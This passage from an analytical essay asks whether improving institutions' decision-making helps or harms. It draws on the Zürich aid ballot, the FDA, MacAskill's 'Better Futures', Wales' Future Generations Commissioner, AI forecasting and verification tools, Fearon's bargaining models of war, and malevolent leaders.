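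The generic model leaves out accidental harm because the project thought such harm depends too much on the details of a plan. But the project meant to use the model to rank the world's most important institutions. A reformer who works from such a ranking has therefore selected mostly by importance, and still needs to check the goals of whichever institution ranks highest.

#### The vote in Zürich

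In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Switzerland, launched a ballot initiative to increase the city of Zürich's foreign aid budget and direct it to more effective projects. In *EAF’s ballot initiative doubled Zurich’s development aid*, the campaigners admit that their first version was poor. It would have raised the budget from $3 million to $87 million a year and relied too much on randomised trials. After the city council and influential charities reacted badly, its chance of passing fell below 1 per cent. The campaigners withdrew it in return for changes to the council's counterproposal, which won 69.7 per cent of the vote in November 2019. The counterproposal raised the budget to about $8 million a year and told the city to base its grants on research into effectiveness and cost-effectiveness.

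The Effective Institutions Project estimated that the new law would produce between 700 and 25,000 WELLBYs a year. A WELLBY is a year of life adjusted for wellbeing. The campaign cost about $220,000, most of it the value of senior staff time, and at the start the foundation had put its chance of success at 9 per cent. With these and other uncertainties included, the project compared the campaign with two kinds of charity:

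| Use of $100,000 | WELLBYs, likely range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Zürich campaign | 40 to 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Cash transfers to poor households | 180 to 900 | 400 |
| Anti-malaria programmes | 1,500 to 8,500 | 4,000 |

The campaign looks better than cash transfers and worse than malaria prevention, but its range is so wide that it could be better or worse than both.

The project saw no significant risk that a better aid policy would serve the city at other people's expense. That seems right, but it was an easy case because an aid budget exists to help people elsewhere. A defence ministry would have been a much harder case.

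Zürich is also a mixed example of selective improvement. The law's rule about research improves decisions in a department with good goals, but its larger budget gives foreigners more weight in the city's spending, which is closer to goal change. The campaigners could estimate roughly how much the budget would grow, but they were unsure how the city would allocate the money and expected much of it to go to large local charities. So the evidence is better for the change in the city's priorities than for the improvement in its decisions.

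#### The Food and Drug Administration

The other case concerns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and oversees food safety in the United States. During the COVID-19 pandemic it had to make important decisions quickly and with poor information, and it drew criticism for several missteps. The Effective Institutions Project considered whether a better emergency protocol might lower existential risk, and used the generic model to find out if the idea deserved more work.

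Existing estimates of the existential risk from pandemics over the next century ran from 0.0002 to 3 per cent. The project guessed that the FDA could influence between 0.1 and 5 per cent of this risk. At the top of both ranges, the FDA could influence 0.15 percentage points of risk (3 per cent × 5 per cent). Food shortages and all other existential risks add at most another 0.021 points, for a total of 0.171, or about a 1 in 600 chance that the agency decides humanity's future. The project thought 1 in 10,000 was more plausible. It then assumed that reform could remove 60 per cent of the FDA's share of the risk and that half of that reduction would happen without extra effort.

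Multiplying the highest figures gives a reduction of about 0.05 percentage points. The project's more likely range was 0.0001 to 0.001, which does not quite fit the figures behind it. One in 10,000 is 0.01 percentage points, and half of 60 per cent of that is 0.003, three times the top of the range. The project called the calculation back-of-the-envelope, so the mismatch is a minor criticism, but a difference of that size is not a good reason to choose one agency over another.

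The calculation accounts for the FDA's goals through the 60 per cent figure. The project set this figure high partly because making good decisions in an emergency fits the FDA's mission and is what the public wants it to do. An agency with a different mission might have used a faster emergency procedure for another purpose, and the figure could then have been negative.

### Giving power to responsible people

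In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill goes further and proposes increasing the power of people with good goals. He has in mind an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that their abilities grow extremely fast. Governments and leading AI companies would then make many of the most important decisions. He wants the people in charge to be cooperative, thoughtful, humble, morally serious, competent and emotionally stable, and to act for everyone's benefit.

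Outsiders have some influence over who these people are. AI researchers can choose which company to work for, although MacAskill expects them to lose most of this influence once AI does their research. Investors and customers can choose companies too, journalists can expose bad behaviour, and voters can elect better politicians. Aird and Shovelain considered power the riskiest thing to increase, and their threshold for power would require both competence and good intentions. MacAskill's list of virtues includes both.

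The main argument is that the same people will deal with many problems at once, including the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space and the risk of new biological weapons. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected edition of MacAskill's essay series, models this in a footnote. The handling of each problem gets a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. With five problems and independent scores, the expected value is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If one score *x* applies to all five, perhaps because one group handles them all, the expected value is the average of *x*⁵, which is 1/6. That is more than five times as high, although the average score on each problem is still one half. A single bad score lowers the whole product, so it is better to have the good scores together.

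Uncomfortably, this implies that a single decision-maker could be better than many even if that person did somewhat worse on every problem. In the five-problem example, the single decision-maker could score about 28 per cent lower on each and still match the others, because 0.72⁵ ÷ 6 is roughly 1/32. MacAskill found the argument intriguing but wanted people to investigate it much further before acting on it, given the terrible record of centralised power.

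The model also has no futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reply on a discussion forum, calls this a major mistake, since humanity might spread suffering wildlife through the universe or refuse any moral consideration to digital beings. If the first four problems get perfect scores of 1 and a grave moral error gives the fifth a score of −0.2, the future is worth −0.2. If the first four had scored 0.5 each, it would be worth −0.0125. Success on the first four problems therefore makes the result of the moral error sixteen times worse, which is Vaintrob's point about capable institutions with bad goals. The reply concludes that giving humanity more power could be harmful, and the same would apply to a group that is responsible in most respects but has one serious blind spot.

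MacAskill gives four reasons for caution about the proposal:

- A group that tries to win a larger share for its own values will meet resistance, whereas others will help it if they benefit too.
- People who did not know which side they would be on would prefer to make everyone better off, and MacAskill thinks we should often act as if we were in that position.
- Reformers may be wrong about who is responsible, and about how they would behave themselves if they had power.
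- The most valuable futures may be those in which people's moral views converge through argument, and this works better if many different views keep some influence.

The doubt about how people behave once they have power especially matters for selection, because a reformer judges an institution's goals before helping it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests that a person who gains power may give in to temptation, end up surrounded by people who always agree, or gradually stop caring about the original aim. Some may never have understood their own motives, since evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believed they would use power well and then used it for themselves. If so, an institution could pass an honest test of its goals and fail the same test ten years later, partly because of the help it received.

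MacAskill therefore prefers that people empower others rather than themselves, seek influence through public argument, where being right helps, and build systems that spread power out. But he does not think seeking power is always wrong. The campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage took decades to build enough influence to change anything, and well-meaning people can also err by trusting bad actors too much.

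## The case for changing goals or building tools that favour good uses

Selective improvement leaves the worst institutions unchanged. An adviser who refuses to teach forecasting to D, the powerful and harmful institution in the invented example, prevents some extra harm but doesn't reduce the harm D already does. Reformers who want to do more can try to change D's goals or build tools that work badly for D.

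If an institution's power and decision quality stay fixed, the gain from changing its goals is power × decision quality × rise in alignment. Suppose every institution in the example has a decision quality of 0.5. Raising alignment by 0.1 then gains 0.05 in A, which has good goals and a power of 1, and 0.15 in D, which has a power of 3. The gain doesn't depend on how bad D's goals were to begin with. A selective reformer leaves D out, but someone who hopes to change goals would start there if D's goals were as easy to change as A's, which they probably aren't.

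A commenter on Aird and Shovelain's framework suggested that incentives may matter more than morality in large organisations, and Aird agreed that an actor's incentives belong under benevolence. This makes changing goals look a little less hopeless, because it might be enough to change what a ministry's staff are accountable for without making them better people.

### A commissioner for people not yet born

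Institutions can easily ignore future generations, who can't vote, buy anything or sue. Proposals to correct this include parliamentary committees that look decades ahead and officials who speak for future people. Vaintrob would say that an existing government improves institutional decision-making when it sets up a committee to assess existential risks, but was unsure whether founding a new institution should count.

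Wales has, to some extent, both changed institutions' goals and built tools that favour good uses. In 2015 its elected assembly passed the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act, which requires more than forty public bodies, including councils and health boards, to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises these bodies and can review how they work. The commissioner cannot overrule them, but a body that receives a formal recommendation must take reasonable steps to follow it unless it has a good reason not to.

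People most often connect the office with the cancellation of a motorway, a relief road around Newport that the Welsh Government had planned at a cost of well over £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed the road, and in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it even though the planning inspector had supported it. But Drakeford cited the cost as well as the environmental damage, and a first minister short of money might have cancelled it without a commissioner.

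Official reviews have been mixed. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2020 that public bodies could show they were applying the Act's principles, but needed to apply them better to achieve the change the law intended. A committee of the Welsh parliament was harsher in 2021, finding that public bodies had not done enough to change their cultures and that short-term funding hindered long-term planning. Both reviews were mostly about how organisations work. Neither could show that anyone in 2060 will be better off, and it is hard to see how any review could yet. The law seems to have changed what officials have to consider, and sometimes how they plan, but its effect on their final decisions is much less clear.

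The Welsh case partly answers the objection that reformers have no right to choose an institution's goals, since elected representatives chose the goals in Wales. The commissioner still doesn't know what future people would want. They will presumably want clean water, but it is harder to say whether they would have wanted the motorway.

### Better aims in incompetent hands

Vaintrob thought that improving institutions' goals carried little risk, except when an institution's work backfires. For example, an animal welfare group might campaign so clumsily that it puts people off the cause. If it switched its focus to farmed animals, arguably a better aim, it might put people off that cause too, which could be worse. In the formula, such a group has negative decision quality. With a power of 1 and a decision quality of −0.2, raising its alignment from 0.5 to 0.8 increases its harm from 0.10 to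 0.16.

Vaintrob guessed that these groups are rare, or have little effect, and don't last long. This is plausible for an organisation that can't survive if its work fails, but a charity whose donors never see the results could last for decades.

The difficulty of changing goals is probably a bigger problem. Vaintrob suggested that shifting an institution's aims may be so hard that reformers achieve little for their effort, or that many institutions already have good enough aims and mostly lack the ability to pursue them. If an institution has an alignment of 0.6 and a decision quality of 0.5, a forecasting course that raises decision quality by 0.1 adds 0.06 per unit of power. To gain as much by changing goals, reformers would have to raise alignment by 0.12, and they may face opponents pushing the other way, whereas few people would campaign against the course.

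For these reasons, Vaintrob didn't want the field to work on goals alone, though a broad project might improve goals first and decisions later. Vaintrob also suggested that people who develop decision-making tools without choosing who gets them should probably build "asymmetric weapons", which are easier to use for the common good than against it.

### From weapons to institutions

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog under that pen name, introduced the distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). A symmetric weapon works equally well for both sides. Violence is symmetric because having a good cause doesn't make anyone better at fighting. Logical debate is asymmetric because people who are right should find it easier to produce good evidence. In the passage that LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes, Alexander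 limits this claim to ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, and admits that these may never occur.

Alexander's follow-up, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), raised the worry that an asymmetric weapon such as debate can favour the wrong side. Its example comes from Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes people in the Amazon who spend days preparing bitter manioc. Their method removes cyanide, but badly prepared manioc poisons people so slowly that those who follow the custom can't explain why it matters. A clever critic could win a debate against them, and villagers who then abandoned the custom would gradually be poisoned. Debate favours the side whose reasons are easier to state, and that side is often, but not always, right.

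Dan from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, applied the distinction to tools. A productivity trick helps people do more of whatever they are doing, whereas a rationality technique helps them do more when doing more is a good idea. For example, typing faster helps an engineer finish a product sooner even if nobody will buy it, but learning to ask whether anybody will buy it may lead the engineer to stop. However, if "a good idea" means good for the engineer's own aims, the technique would be just as useful to an arms smuggler.

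Carl Shulman's comment on Aird and Shovelain's framework extended the idea to institutions. Shulman argued that many sources of power help with some purposes much more than others, although people usually think of power as something its owner can use for any purpose. Norms of reproducible research give prestige to scientists who get real results, but also make it hard for them to use that prestige to promote a false result. Democracy gives power to people who can win elections, but they then have to keep the public's approval. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, could become very influential and still be unable to send most of its followers to a charity that had failed in large randomised trials. Shulman concluded that altruists should be especially interested in science, debate and betting, while selfish people will prefer power without such limits.

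These limits apply to whoever holds the power, but they don't all protect the same thing. Reproducible science favours what is true, and democracy favours what voters like. Scientists with excellent standards could still develop a nerve gas, and a popular government can still treat foreigners badly. A tool that favours truth will hold back harmful aims only when they depend on somebody believing something false.

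The limits also need maintenance. *Asymmetric institution*, a page of notes linking Shulman's comment to Alexander's essay, points out that such institutions can become corrupt, and that people may trust an institution on subjects where it has no expertise. If GiveWell's donors stopped caring about the trials, its influence would become more like ordinary influence.

### Forecasting

Forecasting, one of the tools that reformers most often recommend, seems to favour truth, but accurate forecasts can also help people plotting a coup. Suppose ten groups in ten countries are each considering a coup that would install a dictator, and each will try only if it believes its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Eight of them have a real chance of 10 per cent but believe it is 60 per cent. The other two have a real chance of 80 per cent but believe it is 40 per cent. Without help, the eight overconfident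 groups try, and on average 0.8 of their coups succeed. With accurate forecasts, only the other two try, but the average number of successful coups doubles to 1.6.

These numbers are invented, and other numbers would give a better result. The example shows that accurate forecasts prevent hopeless plots but also encourage promising ones.

Publicity is the main thing that could stop the plotters, because a government that sees the same forecast can put more guards on the barracks. But plotters will ask their questions in private. A company that sells forecasts could refuse to answer, though this only works if the plotters need the company. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong tools of this kind quickly, and a faction inside a rich government could certainly get enough. So forecasts on published questions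 may be fairly asymmetric, while private forecasting looks close to symmetric.

### Checking factual claims

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes several tools for checking what people say. One would let a reader trace a figure in a news story back to its source. Another would show how reliable a speaker has been on the topic, and a third would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading.

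A dishonest politician could run a speech through these tools and remove whatever they flag. In Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, politicians do respond by using subtler language, but the public still gains a lot, because the source of a claim is hard to fake and removing the crudest rhetoric is useful in itself. This seems right, since politicians whose lies must survive a check of their sources have to tell smaller ones.

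The greater danger comes from whoever runs the checker. If most people learn about the world through AI systems, the owner of a biased system could mislead all of them at once. People may also keep trusting an early, flawed system after better ones appear. Forethought mentions that an elite might keep accurate information for itself and leave everyone else confused. A government that can easily look up everything a minister has said can also look up everything a dissident has said.

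Several rival checkers that show their evidence would reduce these risks, as would Forethought's proposed tests of which AI systems best avoid bias and flattery. These safeguards require a country where people can publish a rival checker without being imprisoned. In such a country, there is a better case that checking claims favours good uses than that forecasting does, because many power grabs depend on the public's ignorance and few honest projects do.

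### Verifying agreements

Suppose two parties each get 6 if both keep an agreement and 3 if both break it. If one secretly breaks it while the other keeps it, the cheater gets 8 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, each party gets more by cheating, so both end up with 3. Forethought imagines an AI auditor that reads one side's confidential files, answers questions that both sides have chosen, reports whether anyone tried to mislead it, and then deletes the data. With a reliable auditor for each side, both can keep the agreement and get 6.

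The parties could be two governments that have agreed to limit a dangerous weapon, or two cement companies that have agreed to keep prices high. Either pair gains 6 in total, but if the companies' customers lose 10, the overall effect of the price agreement is a loss of 4.

Cartels often collapse because their members cheat, and a good auditor would remove that weakness. It would be difficult to design software that helps governments cooperate but refuses to help companies collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on how AI systems can cooperate, notes that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. To tell them apart, someone has to look at who is outside the agreement and what it does to them.

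One possible safeguard is to require the parties to publish their agreement but let them keep their files secret. Most arms treaties could still go ahead under this rule, but an illegal price-fixing deal could not. The auditor would have to enforce the rule, though, and criminals would look for an auditor that didn't. Forethought considers confidential tools especially open to abuse by price-fixers, crime rings and people planning coups. It also expects verification to be among the hardest of the tools it discusses to build, because a dishonest party may give the auditor fake records. The auditor might eventually need robots to visit offices and interview staff.

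### Choosing what to build first

Forethought first made its case for such tools in 2025. It favoured tools for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and verification. It also favoured AI systems that help people reflect on moral questions, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as systems that stop people ordering the ingredients of a pandemic virus.

Forethought's argument was mostly about timing. It doubted that anyone could bring a useful tool forward by decades, but thought that a few months might matter when AI is improving quickly. If a system that can design dangerous viruses will arrive in March and the screening system in September, speeding up the screening system by seven months means it arrives first. One group can do this alone, for instance by collecting good training data or writing a test that developers compete on, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require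 many people to agree. Forethought thought perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be doing this kind of work.

The 2025 article dealt with misuse in a short paragraph, which warned about small cliques, extortion, and people using commitment tools to fix important choices permanently before they were wise enough to make them. By 2026 Forethought had become more cautious about coordination tools in general. It now calls the ones it wants "defence-favoured" and says that carelessly accelerating the whole category could do harm.

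Forethought still thinks careful projects are worth pursuing, partly because the benefits could be very large, including making it easier to organise against abusers. This is close to the general case for value-neutral improvement and is open to the same doubts. Forethought also expects somebody to build the tools anyway, so careful people who start early can influence which versions exist and who gets them. The chance to have that influence is a good reason to get involved, though a weaker reason to hurry.

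The argument that concerns asymmetry is that some uses offer little scope for abuse. Forethought's examples include an open system that interviews the members of a group, summarises where they disagree and proposes something most of them can accept, and a program that searches a constitution or company charter for loopholes. A would-be autocrat could also use a list of loopholes, so Forethought adds the condition that access be wide and open. If everyone sees the list while the constitution is still a draft, the drafters can close the loopholes. If the constitution is old and takes years to amend, an autocrat may exploit a loophole before anyone can close it. Forethought says it doesn't yet know which coordination tools are best, and has asked for more analysis of the harms.

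### Skills that also serve threats

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Drescher quoted on rivals' gains cancelling out, gives a more basic reason for doubt. It argues that people and AI systems need largely the same abilities to cooperate as they do to exploit each other. To find a deal that suits someone, a negotiator has to understand what they want, which can also reveal where they are vulnerable. Learning to send messages that others believe helps swindlers as well as honest people. People who can commit themselves to keeping a promise can usually also commit themselves to carrying out a threat.

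Designers also cannot simply remove the coercive part. People sign contracts with strangers because a court will punish whoever breaks the contract, and groups uphold their norms by punishing members who ignore them. An AI system that could never impose a penalty might be safe but of little use for making people keep an agreement.

The paper nevertheless hypothesises that large, widespread gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall, because those who cooperate benefit by definition and harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. It also cites the history of cells combining into organisms and tribes into states. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper itself says that competition between groups probably drove these changes, and large states have fought very large wars. The claim that gains in coercion cancel out is also most convincing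 when coercion only transfers wealth. For weapons, the paper relies on deterrence and says that destruction has not increased since nuclear weapons arrived, but one nuclear war would be enough to change that conclusion.

Even very wide access leaves out people who will be born in 2100, because they can't take part in negotiations held now. That is a reason to also want something like the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales.

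*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* ends its discussion of downsides with the question of which skills might help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is a channel for messages that are free to send, because a listener who keeps losing out can stop listening. Trusted mediators and reputation systems may help honest people more than liars. Legal contracts may also be safer than tools that let one party bind itself alone, since a blackmailer could use such tools to commit to a threat, while a contract needs the other side's signature. But two parties can also sign a contract that harms others, as cement companies would if they colluded against their customers, so for some agreements a reformer would also have to ask the customers.

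## Do institutions do harm by error, by intent or by circumstance?

The case for improving institutions in general relies on a guess that malice is rare. People who would rather choose which institutions to help, or change those institutions' goals, are usually less sure of this. Part of the disagreement is factual, and it is easier to examine if we separate harm done by error, by intent and by circumstance.

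A town council does harm by error if it misjudges the risk of flooding because its map is thirty years out of date, and so approves houses on a flood plain. It does harm by intent if it has an accurate map and approves the houses anyway, since the builder pays well and the buyers will come from elsewhere. Intent here includes not caring about the harm as well as wanting it. Harm by circumstance occurs when each party reasons well and the joint result is still bad. For example, two councils on opposite banks of a river might each build a flood wall, which pushes water towards the other bank, so the other council builds a higher one. Both have good maps and neither wants to flood anybody, but they spend a great deal of money and end up no safer.

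A better surveyor would help the council with the old map avoid its mistake. The indifferent council might use the same surveyor to find plots that will stay dry until the last house is sold. The riverside councils would just build better walls, but they need an agreement about their height and some reason to believe the other side will keep it.

The effect of a general improvement in decision-making depends on how much harm comes from error, intent and circumstance. Suppose error causes 50 units of harm, intent 20 and circumstance 30. If better reasoning cuts harm from error by a fifth, raises harm from intent by a fifth and leaves harm from circumstance unchanged, total harm falls from 100 to 94. If error instead causes 20 units and intent 50, the total rises to 106. Nobody has measured the real shares, and many actual cases involve more than one source.

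A rough way to distinguish error, circumstance and intent is to imagine explaining everything to the institution. If it would then change course, the harm came from error. If it would carry on but would gladly sign an agreement that also bound its rivals, the harm came from circumstance. If it would carry on and refuse the agreement, the harm came from intent.

### Mistakes, and the invasion of Iraq

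Economists who study government spending use a similar distinction. *State effectiveness* (Bandiera, Callen and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on governments in poorer countries, treats corruption separately from "passive" waste, where officials mean no harm but the spending system is inefficient. A health ministry may overpay for syringes because every hospital orders its own, or because an official takes bribes from the supplier. The loss could be the same, but a better purchasing system fixes the problem of separate ordering almost by itself, while a corrupt official will look for a way round it.

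The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a harder case. Suppose the analysts had put the chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction at 70 per cent, instead of calling it "highly probable". Whether that would have stopped the invasion depends on how sure the policymakers needed to be. If they valued an invasion at +10 when the weapons existed and −20 when they didn't, they would invade at any probability above two-thirds, so an estimate of 70 per cent would not have stopped them. If they valued a mistaken invasion at −30 instead, they would need 75 per cent, and the same estimate would have stopped them. And if they wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whether or not he had the weapons, no estimate of that chance would have changed their decision.

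The 80,000 Hours account doesn't settle which of these is closest. It describes the process as lacking rigour at best and heavily biased at worst, and says the decision depended on the impressions of a few people with complex motives. Motivated reasoning, in which people reason their way towards what they already want to believe, makes error and intent hard to separate here. An official may sincerely believe a bad estimate because he wants the war. Requiring officials to write down their probabilities so that other people can check them might help, but it would help much less if the same officials could choose which analysts to listen to.

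### Wars between governments that reason well

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two governments that make no mistakes would ever fight when both could do better by dividing what they want, as in the earlier example of the disputed province.

In a simple example of his model, two governments, A and B, dispute a piece of land worth 1 to each. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5 of the land, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 0.3, which means A gets less than 0.7. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

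In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war are *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, the range of acceptable settlements runs from *p* − *c*ᴬ to *p* + *c*ᴮ. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so the range exists whenever that sum is above zero. The costs are measured relative to what is at stake, so a government that cares greatly about the land has a small *c* even if the war would kill many of its soldiers.

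The result holds only if leaders don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they can usually divide it in principle, since governments can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why the two governments would miss the settlement. The governments may have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

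#### Secrets and bluffs

B usually knows better than A how much a war would hurt B. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's cost is 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is only 0.1. If A demands 0.7 of the land, B will give way in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will give way if its cost is 0.3 and fight if it is 0.1. War is worth 0.5 to A, so the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than the 0.7 A could get for certain. A therefore makes no mistake in choosing the larger demand, even though it carries a 40 per cent chance of war.

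Asking B doesn't help, because B would claim to have the low cost whether or not it was true. Fearon proves that in a bargaining game like this one, if A doesn't pick its demand at random, announcements that cost nothing to make don't change the risk of war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. A government can make a threat more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilising its army, but that can itself make war more likely.

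Better information would prevent war here. If A could find out B's true cost, it would demand 0.7 when that cost is low and 0.9 when it is high, and there would be no war. But A gets all of the benefit. Its expected result rises from 0.74 to 0.82, while B gets the same 0.3 or 0.1 it would have had anyway.

The result is worse for B if A initially thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that B's cost was high. The larger demand would then be worth 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, so A would make the safe demand of 0.7. Good intelligence would prevent no war here and would only let A take another 0.2 from B if B turned out to be weak. An adviser offering to improve A's intelligence would therefore want to know what A is like.

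One side's better intelligence may contribute to a war. Just before their 1904 war, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon traces much of this disagreement to Japan's far superior intelligence service and to what its leaders knew about their own army's reforms. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise, but Russia refused because it thought a weaker country would have to settle for less. The Japanese couldn't simply correct the Russians, because the Russians had no reason to believe them and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

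A source that both governments trusted might have helped in 1904. More spies for Japan alone probably would not have.

Fearon also gives some support to people who blame error. When a rival refuses to back down, a rational leader should infer that the rival may be stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis had reasoned this way about their chances of winning. He suggests that ordinary limits on people's ability to reason may explain disagreements about military strength better than secrets do. If so, leaders are making errors that a forecasting course could try to correct.

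#### Promises nobody can enforce

Governments can also fight when they agree about everything, including who would win. Suppose governments A and B dispute land that yields 1 unit a year for ten years, and each side would lose 1 unit in a war. A has a 0.4 chance of winning today, but it is growing stronger, and in a year its chance will be 0.7. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If B waits, it can get at most 1 in the first year. After that, A will leave B only what B could expect from fighting, which is 0.3 × 9 − 1 = 1.7. B attacks because waiting would bring it at most 2.7.

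A can expect only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from a war now, so if B took 6 of the 10 units and A took 4, each would gain 1 compared with fighting. But A would have to keep accepting that share after becoming strong enough to demand far more. A may intend to, but B has no way to enforce the agreement, and there is no court or police force above the two governments to do it.

More accurate forecasts can make preventive war more likely. A government that failed to foresee its neighbour's rise would have no reason to attack and would keep the peace for at least another year. Fearon says that such wars happen partly because the two governments agree about their relative power.

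Fearon sees some of this logic in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise never to use its future strength against Austria in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thinks this made German leaders readier to risk war, though he doesn't think it was the only cause, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid.

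A large advantage in striking first creates the same difficulty. In the example of land worth 1, with a cost of 0.1 to each side, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. To be content with peace, A must get more than 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and B more than 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Together they need more than 1.2, but the land is worth only 1. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of possible settlements, which makes the problem of secrets harder to solve.

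Monitoring tools like those 80,000 Hours recommends would help if the victim of a broken agreement could still respond. In the ten-year example, an inspector could report in the second year that A had taken more than its share, but B would be too weak to do much about it, and B foresaw this before it attacked. B needs A to give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did roughly this, when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

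Better reasoning could reduce harm by circumstance by helping diplomats invent such arrangements. But both governments could have perfect forecasts and still have no arrangement to sign.

### Leaders who want the harm

Fearon leaves out leaders who gain from a war while their citizens bear its costs, although he thinks they are very important in practice. They are easy to add to the model. If the leader of A bears none of the cost of war and expects to gain 0.15 from it personally, perhaps in popularity, the least the leader will accept rises to 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. B will concede no more than 0.7, so no settlement is acceptable to both sides, and better information will not change that.

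This leader is merely selfish. In an essay from 2020, Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are concerned with a rarer and worse type. They use four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends.
- Narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance with a great need for admiration.
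- Psychopathy, which combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt.
- Sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain.

Most people have some of these traits to a small degree. Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of them, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. All three ordered enormous atrocities, and each seems to have taken a personal interest in the suffering of particular victims.

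Malevolent people could be rare in the population and still fairly common in high office, because several malevolent traits involve an obsession with power. To use invented figures, if 1 person in 100 is malevolent and malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top, they will hold about 9 per cent of the top positions. Althaus and Baumann say only that malevolent people might be over-represented among business, military and political leaders, and cite some studies that suggest this. The claim that malice is uncommon is about people in general and may not hold for rulers.

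Malevolent leaders also seem more willing to take risks and make threats, which can rule out a bargain even if nothing else changes. A leader who likes risk might value a share *x* of the land at *x*², so that half the land is worth a quarter as much to him as the whole. A war with a 0.6 chance of winning is still worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to him, but he now needs about 0.71 of the land to find peace equally good. B will still give up at most 0.7, so no division satisfies both. Fearon thought few state leaders had such a taste for risk, and named Hitler as a possible exception.

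Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence that personality caused the atrocities is not strong. Political instability and extreme ideologies could explain much of what happened under these dictators. Historians may also be more likely to notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. But Althaus and Baumann point out that some people who rose to power in fairly autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, introduced relatively beneficial policies. This suggests that the person in charge makes some difference, at least where there are few other restraints. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident about the wider effects on war and public institutions.

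The most important question for an adviser is which kind of mistake better reasoning would remove. A sadistic ruler who learns to forecast more accurately may avoid a disastrous invasion, which is good for nearly everyone. But he may also learn which of his generals is about to turn on him, which could help him stay in power.

#### The plan to kill Hitler

Some British officers faced a version of this problem in 1944, when the Special Operations Executive, which organised sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, drew up Operation Foxley, a plan to assassinate Hitler. Opponents feared that his death would make him a martyr. They also argued that he was such a poor strategist that he was helping the Allies, and that a more competent successor might be harder to beat. The British never carried out the plan.

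Taken at face value, the argument about strategy is the same as Vaintrob's point that institutions with bad goals do less damage when they pursue those goals badly. But it assumes that a successor would have had the same goals and kept fighting. A successor who reasoned better might have seen that Germany had lost and asked for peace, which could have saved a very large number of lives.

Hitler's incompetence protected the Allied armies far more than it protected people already in his power. In the spring and summer of 1944, while Germany was losing the war, German and Hungarian officials deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of whom were murdered at Auschwitz. Hitler's government was bad at strategy but efficient at killing, so a single measure of its decision quality would be of little use in judging which improvement would have done the most harm.

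### Do stronger states treat people better?

Cases like these can support almost any view, so studies of many countries are worth looking at. Political scientists have mostly studied state capacity, a government's ability to get things done, such as collecting taxes and controlling its own police. State capacity differs from decision quality, though a government that decides badly will probably find most of these things harder.

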